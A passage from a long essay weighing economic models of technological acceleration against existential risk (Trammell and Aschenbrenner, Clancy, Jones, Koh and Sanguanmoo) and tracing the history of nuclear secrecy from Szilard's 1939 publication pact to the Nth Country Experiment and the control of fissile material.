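The same delay is a serious problem for the larger reforms that Kemp wants, as do Acemoglu and Johnson. British workers waited decades for a fair share of what the factories produced, and most of society survived the wait, but a civilisation might not survive such a wait if a biological weapon were easy to make. Anyone who thinks only a different economic system can make dangerous knowledge safe therefore has a strong reason to support slowing that knowledge in the meantime.

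Bostrom recommends starting with the fields where the danger seems greatest. Governments could track key biological materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, protect whistleblowers, and have DNA made by a few closely monitored suppliers instead of on machines that anyone can buy. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long. But a country can introduce most of them without a new world authority or constant surveillance of everyone, and can repeal them if they fail.

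## The case for faster progress and its economic models

Advocates of faster progress think ignorance is a greater danger than new knowledge, while advocates of restraint and of institutional governance both see new knowledge as something to control.

### Safety as a product of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch gives the philosophical version of this view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that with enough knowledge people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to. He points out that many cholera victims must have died within sight of a fire that could have boiled their drinking water, not knowing that boiling would help. Deutsch opposes the precautionary principle, the rule of avoiding anything not known to be safe, because it rests on the assumption that people are safe in their present ignorance. He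 also expects open societies to stay ahead of their enemies by learning faster.

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress, which promotes the study of progress, describes safety as something people achieve, like wealth or health. His history of factory safety illustrates this. Early factories maimed many workers, and engineers had to invent guards and safer machines. But this knowledge alone was not enough, because employers had little reason to install the safer equipment until the early twentieth century, when new laws made them pay for injuries whoever was at fault.

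Buterin's defensive acceleration covers only protective technologies, while Deutsch and Crawford defend progress much more generally. One reason to defend it this broadly is that protective knowledge may be impossible to separate from dangerous knowledge. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) quotes von Neumann's 1955 warning that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. Clancy replies that even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society.

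The case for faster progress is very strong for ordinary diseases, because people die of them every day, but much weaker for natural disasters that could end humanity. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or about 0.01% over a century. Protecting against asteroids is therefore not urgent, and any urgency about preventing extinction comes from human-made dangers.

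Deutsch holds that an innovation can do only finite harm, and perhaps unlimited good, unless it ends the growth of knowledge. But the dispute is about innovations that might end it. Whether faster progress makes that outcome more likely is partly a mathematical question.

### Passing through danger more quickly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk, which builds up year by year. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. More advanced technology may raise that chance by letting more people engineer pathogens, or lower it by letting doctors detect new diseases and develop vaccines.

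Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of development in which the yearly risk is 1%, and is safe afterwards. If this takes 100 years, its chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or 37%. If technology develops twice as fast and the stage takes 50 years, the chance rises to 61%.

The same reasoning works when the risk varies. The chance of surviving is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the cumulative risk, the sum of the yearly risks over all future time. One can also add up *X* by level of technology instead of by year. Each level contributes its yearly risk divided by the speed at which people pass through it, so moving faster reduces every contribution. In this model, acceleration therefore improves the chance of surviving, even though dangerous technologies arrive sooner and people living through it might reasonably conclude that it was making things worse.

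If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and a temporary acceleration cannot prevent it. Stopping technology permanently would not prevent it either, because people would then face the current yearly risk forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

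This is a serious objection to the general slowdown that Tanny's argument suggests, but the model gives no reason to expect safety at the end of the dangerous stretch. It also assumes that everything affecting the risk, including defences and institutions, speeds up together.

### Richer societies and safety

To fill the first gap, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the most that people could consume with current technology and *x* is the share they do consume. The exponent α measures how quickly the risk rises as technology improves, and β measures how quickly it falls as people give up consumption.

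In the simulation, α = 1 and β = 2, so doubling technology also doubles the danger. People can cancel the increase by consuming only 71% of what the new technology allows, because 0.71² is about a half. They still consume 41% more than before. This works only if β is larger than α. If β is smaller, people can hold the danger down only by becoming steadily poorer as technology advances.

Whether they will want to make the sacrifice depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve anyone's life. A second car is worth less than the first, but a rich person loses at least as much by dying as a poor one. As people get richer, the planner therefore spends a growing share of their potential consumption on safety. The yearly risk rises at first and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential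 risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. Civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard 1.5 as a central estimate.

In their simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, peaks in around 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving from today on is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because in the long run the yearly risk falls by just 0.4% a year and takes more than 170 years to halve. A permanent change in growth matters much more. Doubling the growth rate would halve the time spent at each level of technology and raise the chance of survival to at least 81%. Halving the growth rate would lower it to 42% or less.

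There is some evidence that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy mentions that health has taken a growing share of research spending in rich countries, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But people who pay for health care mostly benefit from it themselves, while protection against extinction also benefits everyone who pays nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the true figure is much higher, because regulation and preparation for smaller disasters also reduce the risk. Even a hundred times Ord's estimate would be only about 0.01% of world output.

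### When each advance carries its own risk

All this assumes that danger comes from living with a technology, whereas transition risk comes from introducing it. If twenty future advances each carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is 0.98^20, or 67%, whether people make them in twenty years or two hundred. Stopping after the tenth would raise that chance to 82%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write a more general version in which the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 0, only time matters, and when it is 1, only the number of advances does. Above 1, advances are more dangerous when they come close together. One would expect this if a few inspectors or safety researchers had to check them all. Doubling the speed multiplies the cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1), which gives these chances of surviving the same twenty advances:

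| ζ | Original speed | Twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 56% |

These figures leave out any response from the planner, who might spend more on safety as advances came faster. If the planner responds optimally and people are already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces total risk unless ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. But this result depends heavily on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens costs the same however many laboratories are at work, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the savings, and that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous.

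The growth economist Charles Jones modelled technology as a game of Russian roulette in 2016 and used a similar model for AI in 2024. Both models correspond to ζ = 1, so the number of advances matters but their speed does not. If γ is above 1, Jones's planner develops technology up to a certain level and then stops, because further wealth is no longer worth the risk of another advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast people should move through a series of advances they will make in any case, while Jones asks how many they should make. This largely explains why faster progress is better in their model, while stopping is eventually better in his.

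In a fuller model that Clancy describes, Jones lets inventors choose between ordinary and life-saving technology. As people become richer, safety becomes more valuable to them than growth, so more inventors work on saving lives. The number of inventors is limited, so growth slows even though it isn't dangerous in this model.

The order of advances can matter even when their speed does not. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers an argument for hurrying superintelligence because, if it arrives early and shares human aims, it may help people avoid most of the risks from later technologies. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk, two other technologies carry 2% each, and a well-behaved AI would remove both of the smaller risks. Building AI first then gives a 90% chance of survival. Building it last is better only if the delay reduces the risk from AI to about 6% or less. That seems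 possible because safety researchers would have more time, so the argument for hurrying depends on how much they could achieve with it.

### When faster progress raises the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which their main result reverses. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology develops, and multiply the yearly risk by 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is the number of years from now. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

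Advocates of restraint fear something similar, that judgement and institutions will improve at their own pace while research speeds up. Diplomats may need ten years to negotiate a treaty however quickly laboratories work. But in the optimistic model, the planner adjusts safety immediately at every level of technology. The two sides therefore disagree about whether safety measures arrive sooner when technology does, which they could study.

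Competition is another reason to doubt the assumption of a single planner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner bears the full cost of safety and receives the full benefit. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that gives up speed for safety may lose to a rival. If growth makes the prize larger, teams may become less careful as the world gets richer, whereas the planner becomes more careful. Stronger institutions for governing competition would make Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic model more realistic, so the case for faster progress partly depends on them.

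Acceleration can help even if policy is imperfect, for example if a planner cares little about the distant future. Slow progress can even have an effect similar to impatience, because poorer people spend less on safety. But someone must eventually weigh the value of more consumption against survival and act on the answer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments now fall far short of this even by conventional standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their result is not an argument against regulation, because faster growth in their model reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

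### What a year of science is worth

Clancy, an economist at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, quantifies a narrower trade-off. His employer was considering grants to make scientific institutions more effective. Such grants would probably make people richer and healthier, but they might also help terrorists engineer viruses sooner. He compares a future in which science carries on as usual with one in which it stops for a year.

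In his model, a year of science eventually raises everyone's income by 0.25% and accounts for about 56% of a year's normal gain in life expectancy. Discoveries take about 20 years to become technology, and the technology takes another 54 to spread, so these benefits reach the average person after 74 years. The harm comes much sooner, because more people become able to make dangerous viruses around 2038, and a pandemic takes only weeks or months to spread worldwide. Pausing science for a year delays this dangerous period by a year.

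Clancy explains the trade-off with an imaginary parent who can delay the danger until a year after her child is born. Suppose *d* is the added chance that the child dies in a dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the delay is worth 2*d* lifetimes. But the delay also means losing a year of science, which makes the grandchild's life about 0.39% worse, mainly because it is shorter. The benefit equals the loss when *d* is about 0.2%.

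His full calculations give similar answers. In a simple version with steady population growth, the break-even point is 0.15% added mortality a year. That is about 12 million deaths, somewhat more than *The Economist*'s estimate of 10 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2021. In a version that models health more realistically, the break-even point is 0.13%.

Clancy measures the return on science against giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If science brings no new danger, a dollar spent on it does about 70 times as much good in the realistic version of his model and 331 times as much in the simple one. The difference comes almost entirely from how science affects the number of people alive in the distant future. He prefers a figure of around 60, which seems sensible because the simple version assumes that a one-year pause in science slows population growth forever.

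These returns are an average over all of science, so they are of little use in judging any particular experiment. A funder could accept the whole calculation and still refuse to pay for a search for more lethal viruses. Clancy himself treats research that makes viruses more dangerous as an exception.

### What the forecasters disagreed about

To estimate the danger, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated 59 questions about long-run risks. About half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with good records of predicting near-term events. Each group worked separately at first, then the two mixed, and participants revised their forecasts throughout. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on short-term questions and for predicting what other participants would say.

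For biological risks, Clancy had forecasts from up to 89 superforecasters but only 14 biosecurity experts. He used their answers to work out the added risk in each year of the dangerous period:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% |
| Added yearly chance of dying | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
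| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 times | 48 times |

Leaving extinction aside, science is worth its risks by either group's estimates. In the simple version of the model, the break-even level of risk is about four times the experts' estimate and over seventy times the superforecasters'. But the experts' implied risk of extinction is 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. The two groups disagree much less about whether a large engineered pandemic will happen than about whether one would kill everybody.

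Clancy then asks how valuable the long-term future would have to be for the risk of extinction to outweigh the benefits of science. On the superforecasters' figures and the realistic version of health, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 years of the world's present welfare. On the experts' figures, 95 years would be enough. Many people would expect civilisation to last another century if it avoids disaster, so the decision depends on which group to believe.

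Clancy gives three reasons for siding with the superforecasters. Participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Those who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of asteroid strikes and other natural disasters, which suggests general pessimism. In an earlier study, experts had forecast the number of biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, and the middle of their range implied 2.75, but only one seems to have happened.

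The last reason is weak. If the true average were 2.75 attacks per decade, about a quarter of decades would still have one attack or none. The record is evidence only against the top of the experts' range, 5.4. The correlation between unrelated fears is more persuasive, though a general pessimist could still be right about viruses.

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right. Even if the experts are right instead, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that slowing science would come too late. He also sees an even chance that faster science would help people get out of danger sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He declines to multiply this small chance by the value of the future because he distrusts models so far removed from experience.

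In Clancy's realistic version, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the world's present welfare. A 6% chance that the experts are right about extinction risk outweighs this if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. This calculation leaves out the chance that faster science would reduce the risk of extinction, so it is not a case for pausing science. But it shows that being more than 90% confident in progress does not settle whether to speed science up. Clancy advises funding faster science and, separately, measures against biological catastrophe, which is reasonable as long as funders pay for both.

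Clancy's model can also be used to test the claim that knowledge produces safety. Suppose better science starts the dangerous period a year earlier but makes each dangerous year a little safer. He assumes a 2% yearly chance that some great change, perhaps from AI, ends the period, so it lasts 50 years on average. Starting a year earlier therefore adds about 2% to the time in danger. To offset this, a year's worth of better science would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2%, but he estimates that a year of science normally cuts ordinary mortality by only 0.26%.

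Researchers can do much better in an emergency. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers concerned COVID-19. The tournament's experts also expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, from 0.41% to 0.13% by Clancy's calculation. If science ends the dangerous period, speeding it up may shorten that period. Deutsch's and Crawford's arguments depend on something like this being true.

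### Offence, defence and the attackers' lag

Clancy also expects faster science to shift the balance from offence towards defence. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a government defends itself with the latest technology, while small violent groups can use only the technology of *T* years ago. If technology improves by a rate *g* each year, theirs is 1/(1 + *g*)^*T* as good as the government's. Now suppose AI gives them a share *x* of what they lack, by explaining methods that once took years to learn. Their technology is then this fraction of the government's:

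(1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*

If *s* measures how much technology helps defenders and *o* how much it helps attackers, the ratio of defence to offence is

*s* / (*o* × ((1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*))

With *s* equal to *o* and a lag of 20 years, the ratio is:

| Share of the gap that AI closes | 2% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| A quarter | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Half | 1.20 | 1.37 |
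| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without AI, faster growth helps defenders a great deal, which supports Deutsch's confidence in open societies. But if AI closes half the technology gap between attackers and the government, doubling the growth rate raises the ratio of the government's technology to the attackers' only from 1.20 to 1.37. That is still worse for defenders than slow growth without AI. With half the gap closed, the ratio can never exceed 2, however fast technology grows, because the attackers always have at least half of what the government has.

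Lengthening the attackers' lag from 20 years to 40 works about as well as doubling the growth rate. At 2% growth, the longer lag raises the ratio to 2.21 without AI and to 1.38 if AI closes half the gap. Restricting access to dangerous methods may therefore protect people about as well as doubling the rate of scientific progress, and it is probably much easier to do. The best evidence on *x*, the share of the gap that AI closes, comes from trials of novices using AI in the laboratory.

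The formula treats offence and defence as quantities one can divide, but real attacks do not work that way. A defender with twice the technology may still lose to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. A low value of *s* relative to *o* roughly accounts for this, but nobody has measured *s* or *o*.

### Learning before scaling up

The dangers discussed so far were known, but people often introduce a technology without knowing how dangerous it is, which is another reason to go slowly. In 2024 Acemoglu and the economist Todd Lensman published a model in which society learns about a technology's risks over time and firms in many industries decide when to adopt it. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster as people become confident that it is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement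 is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage. Firms adopt it too quickly when other people bear part of the damage.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo distinguish between waiting and learning by doing as ways to discover a technology's side effects. Some side effects appear after enough time has passed, and others only after enough people have used the technology. Waiting delays the benefits, while learning by doing may spread a harmful technology that nobody can withdraw.

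Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 1 a year for 30 years, and a 10% chance of doing damage of 400. Adopting it fully at once is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 400, or −13. If five years of research would reveal whether it is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × 25, or 22.5. If the danger can be discovered only through use, researchers learn nothing by waiting, and the best choice is a five-year trial at a tenth of full scale. The trial is worth about 19 if a tenth of the scale does a tenth of the damage.

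That condition matters a great deal for catastrophes. If a single mistake in the trial could do all the damage, as with a pathogen that spreads by itself, the trial is worth −17. People should then wait if waiting will teach them something, and otherwise give up the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* assumes that harm increases smoothly with scale, so its recommendation suits dangerous experiments less well than products that spread gradually.

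Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose with the information she has, and adjusts it as she learns more. The firm may know more than she does, but it is also more willing to take risks, because it gains more from success or ignores harm to others. The regulator doesn't need to know what the firm knows, because the firm is free to go slower than the cap. When it does, it has usually learned something worrying, and since it is less cautious than society, its decision to slow down makes society better off too.

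Among all the rules Koh and Sanguanmoo consider, including taxes, this cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator cannot tell what the firm knows or wants. With a finite number of possible scales, it is also the only such rule that she would never have a reason to abandon later. This is an advantage because a firm that expects the rules to change may behave differently to influence them. But the proof assumes that she can see the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how anyone would monitor it, which are the hardest parts when several countries are competing.

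### Which assumptions matter most

The models differ partly because their authors place different values on getting richer. Suppose a technology would permanently raise everyone's consumption but might first kill everybody, and that consumption would otherwise stay the same. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, suppose a year of life is now worth four times a year's consumption. The largest risk of extinction worth accepting would be:

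| γ | Tenfold rise in consumption | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% |

When γ is 2, multiplying the prize by a hundred hardly changes the answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern for an extinction risk that grows with the economy up to some limit. If γ is above 1, a planner accepts very little of this risk, however fast growth becomes. If γ is 1 or below, she accepts much more, and faster growth makes her more willing to accept it.

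In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, civilisation has any chance of lasting only if γ is above 1, but the same assumption means that extra consumption soon stops being worth much. Their argument for faster progress is therefore strongest as a case for reaching safety sooner, and offers little support for accepting more danger in return for wealth.

A more important assumption is about whether the danger comes from the passage of time or from new advances. People who live with nuclear arsenals have good reason to hurry towards anything that would make them safer. Hurrying to do an experiment that could cause a pandemic the first time somebody carries it out gains nothing, and not doing it removes the risk. AI probably involves both kinds of danger, since introducing a new system may be risky and living with widely available systems may be too.

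The case for speed also depends on safety measures keeping up with technology. If they do, the models mostly support faster progress for dangers that accumulate with time. If safety depends on treaties, inspectors or public judgement that improve slowly, faster progress can make survival much less likely. Several of the results depend on how quickly institutions respond to a new technology, but none of these economists has measured this.

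## Nuclear weapons and the control of knowledge

The economic models leave open how long people can keep a dangerous method from others. The longest record of people trying to do so comes from nuclear weapons. Physicists began withholding results on fission in 1939, governments took over the secrecy during the war, and the dates of later nuclear tests show how long other countries took to catch up.

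### How close the 1939 pact came

Joliot's refusal ended Szilard's plan to delay papers on fission, but most of the people it needed had already agreed, Fermi reluctantly. In mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists found, as the Paris group had, that fission releases neutrons. They mailed their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi for secrecy. Weart reports that Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality but said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority. He asked the journal to hold the papers.

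Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

When the first French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can grow. He also expected that if the Columbia group stayed silent, Joliot would eventually agree to stop publishing too, because they could read the French results but he could not read theirs.

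Recruitment went quickly. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to wait. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States and could refer newcomers to the plan, also agreed.

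The French first replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already told the press about the Washington group's work. That work concerned a harmless side effect of fission, but a later release from the same service wrongly claimed that the work had anticipated the French discovery. Szilard explained the difference by cable, and Joliot answered that he would publish. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a similar reason for his refusal, which is that a letter had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

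Some of this was avoidable. Two days after Szilard first wrote to Joliot, Fermi wrote to Joliot too, but he did not mention secrecy and said he thought every nuclear laboratory was working on fission. Weart thinks the French might have taken the scheme more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it. Fermi also overestimated the competition. Only the Paris group and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, so only those two laboratories would have had to keep a pact to withhold the crucial number.

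It is much less clear that a successful pact would have made the world safer. By February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each concluded that a reactor would work with a suitable moderator, so silence about neutrons might have gained only months. The French estimate also led George Thomson to warn the British government. He later chaired the committee that concluded a bomb was feasible, and this finding helped persuade the Americans to build one. Weart says Szilard's effort "failed disastrously", but a pact that kept Germany ignorant for a few months could have delayed Britain by just as long.

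### What physicists withheld in 1940

Szilard had more success the next year, partly because he began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper with detailed calculations for a reactor and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Szilard recognised that this was a lot to ask of a physicist who had not yet established a reputation, and suggested supplementing the salaries of people who withheld their work.

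Breit's committee dealt with the same problem more easily by promising to publish withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. This protected physicists' claims to priority, which the French had worried about losing. The war also made physicists more willing to withhold their papers. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

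The most valuable secret was probably Fermi and Anderson's measurement of carbon, but historians disagree about how much keeping it secret mattered. Weart suggests that German physicists might have built reactors with carbon if they had seen it. According to the historian Mark Walker, German army scientists learned that very pure carbon could work but judged it too expensive. If so, secrecy achieved much less. It also misled people it was not aimed at. The French physicists who escaped to England were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them in thinking carbon unlikely to work. Soviet scientists did not take carbon seriously at first either.

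Withholding Turner's prediction of plutonium in May 1940 gained much less time, because the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a very similar route to an explosive that July. Withholding papers also attracted attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the physicists who used to write them were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

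### How much time one silence buys

How long a withheld result stays unknown depends on how many other people are looking for it. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He thought many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by others if publication had not led them to stop looking.

Suppose one laboratory finds a dangerous result and keeps quiet. Every other laboratory working on the question would take two years on average to find it, with the same chance of success each month. If *k* of them would publish, the result comes out after an average of 24/*k* months. The first laboratory's silence therefore delays publication by an average of less than three months if nine others would publish, about five months if five would, and two years if only one would. The last laboratories to join a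 pact add far more delay than the first, and in 1939 the last one needed was Joliot's.

Merton's own figures suggest that many discoveries are less crowded than this. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. The psychologist Dean Simonton later argued that chance could produce this pattern. If the number of people who make each discovery follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the ratio of triples to doubles is *m*/3, so Merton's ratio of 0.285 makes *m* about 0.85. About 63% of the discoveries made would then have had only one discoverer. That figure is rough because Merton's cases are not a random sample, but it suggests that staying silent about a discovery can sometimes gain years, especially when the work is difficult and few people see its importance.

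Weart's list of nuclear discoveries fits both possibilities. In March 1939, three teams, two of them at Columbia, found that fission releases neutrons. In the spring of 1940, only Anderson and Fermi correctly measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Fission was a fashionable subject, unlike carbon absorption, so a physicist deciding whether to publish should first consider who else would do the experiment.

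### Espionage and the Soviet bomb

Secrets are easier to keep from other scientists than from spies. Soviet intelligence learned of Western research on an atomic bomb as early as September 1941. In June 1945, the month before the plutonium bomb was first tested, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the bomb, measurements and a detailed description.

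Meanwhile, the American government was deciding what others could know about the bomb. It published the Smyth Report within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, releasing the general science but withholding the engineering. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then created a category called restricted data, which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) unless officials chose to release it. Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), takes its title from this term. The Act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

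The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Secrecy had kept the design from the public but not from the United States' main rival. Holloway estimates that the spies saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If so, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

### Von Neumann's half decade

By 1955 John von Neumann was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that controlled American nuclear secrets. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that suppressing particular technologies could not solve the problem of dangerous technology. The parts of science are so intertwined, he wrote, that permanently suppressing one would require ending all technological progress. He estimated that military secrecy stayed useful for perhaps half a decade.

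He then argued that a ban would have to be worldwide, because a forbidden technique is close to useful ones and has military value, so states would gain a great deal by breaking the ban. But an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if states had already resolved their conflicts, and then the ban would hardly be needed. He added that only people wholly disillusioned with technology would accept such a prohibition, and that even the then-recent wars had not disillusioned people that much.

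The dates of the first tests allow a rough check on the half decade:

| Country | First atomic bomb | Years behind the US | First full hydrogen bomb | Years behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1955 | 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

Von Neumann's estimate is good for a rival making every effort. But the lags also include the time it took to decide on a bomb, pay for it and make the fissile material. The Soviet Union had the design from the start and still needed four years, so a lag of half a decade reflects the time needed for production as much as the effect of secrecy.

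He was less accurate in predicting that any separation of useful subjects from harmful ones would dissolve within about a decade. Roughly thirty countries now run nuclear power stations, but only nine have nuclear weapons. The separation between nuclear power and weapons has lasted for generations, although the basic physics is in textbooks.

### Three novices and a few dozen experts

In the 1960s, the Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb, to test how much protection the remaining secrets gave. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the laboratory recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. It asked them to use unclassified information to produce a credible design that would give a small country real influence abroad. The physicists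 worked for two to three years, and the laboratory judged that they had succeeded.

The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy no longer protected the basic design, but the physicists had an easier task than a real weapons programme would have. They knew that a bomb was possible, which nobody had known in 1939. When they wanted to test part of their design, they described the test in writing and the laboratory sent back a result. They never had to obtain material, shape it or make the parts fit.

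Making a bomb takes skills that the experiment left out. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designers depend on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and personal contact and cannot get from written instructions. They conclude that if every designer stopped work and trained no successor, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and people who wanted them back would have to do something like inventing them again.

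Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the main evidence. Eugene Wigner, one of Szilard's allies in 1939, advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Soviet physicists trying to copy the American bomb took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain's attempt to copy it, with people who had worked on the original, also took longer and produced a significantly different design. American designers in the 1990s simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that they still needed human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi estimate that the United States had a few dozen fully experienced designers at most.

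The Soviet programme's four years do not show how much of the delay came from missing skills, because a shortage of uranium also held it back. The British case is stronger evidence, because Britain had people with direct experience and still met many practical problems. There is also evidence from the United States, where engineers refurbishing old warheads in the 2000s found that nobody could reliably make one of the materials any more. The people who had made it in the 1980s had left and had kept few records. The engineers relearned the process after several years of delay.

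Skill therefore fades if nobody uses it, but a rich state with the old documents can recover it. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) offers a broader plan. It treats a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that lasting disarmament would mean dismantling all of them, so letting the designers retire would be only one step.

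### Why material mattered more than ideas

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) gives an incomplete list of what a country needs to build a nuclear bomb. Enriched uranium or plutonium comes first, and physicists, money and a test site come later. Clancy similarly says that access to material was a main barrier to terrorists getting a nuclear weapon, while the main barrier to biological weapons was the difficulty of the research.

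Control of material works where secrecy fails because material cannot be copied. A spy can copy a drawing in an evening, but a weapons programme must produce plutonium in a reactor and separate it chemically, or enrich uranium in a plant that takes years to build. Such plants are expensive and difficult to hide, and inspectors can weigh what goes in and what comes out. If inspectors miss some material, whoever diverted it has only that amount, whereas one leaked document can supply every later programme.

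The need to produce bomb material gives other governments something to watch for and years to respond. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had bought a great deal of equipment but had not yet produced enough material for a single bomb. South Africa did produce enough, but American intelligence followed its programme in reasonable detail even though it was fairly small and secret. Governments can use the time to respond only if they have rules and inspectors, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty supplied.

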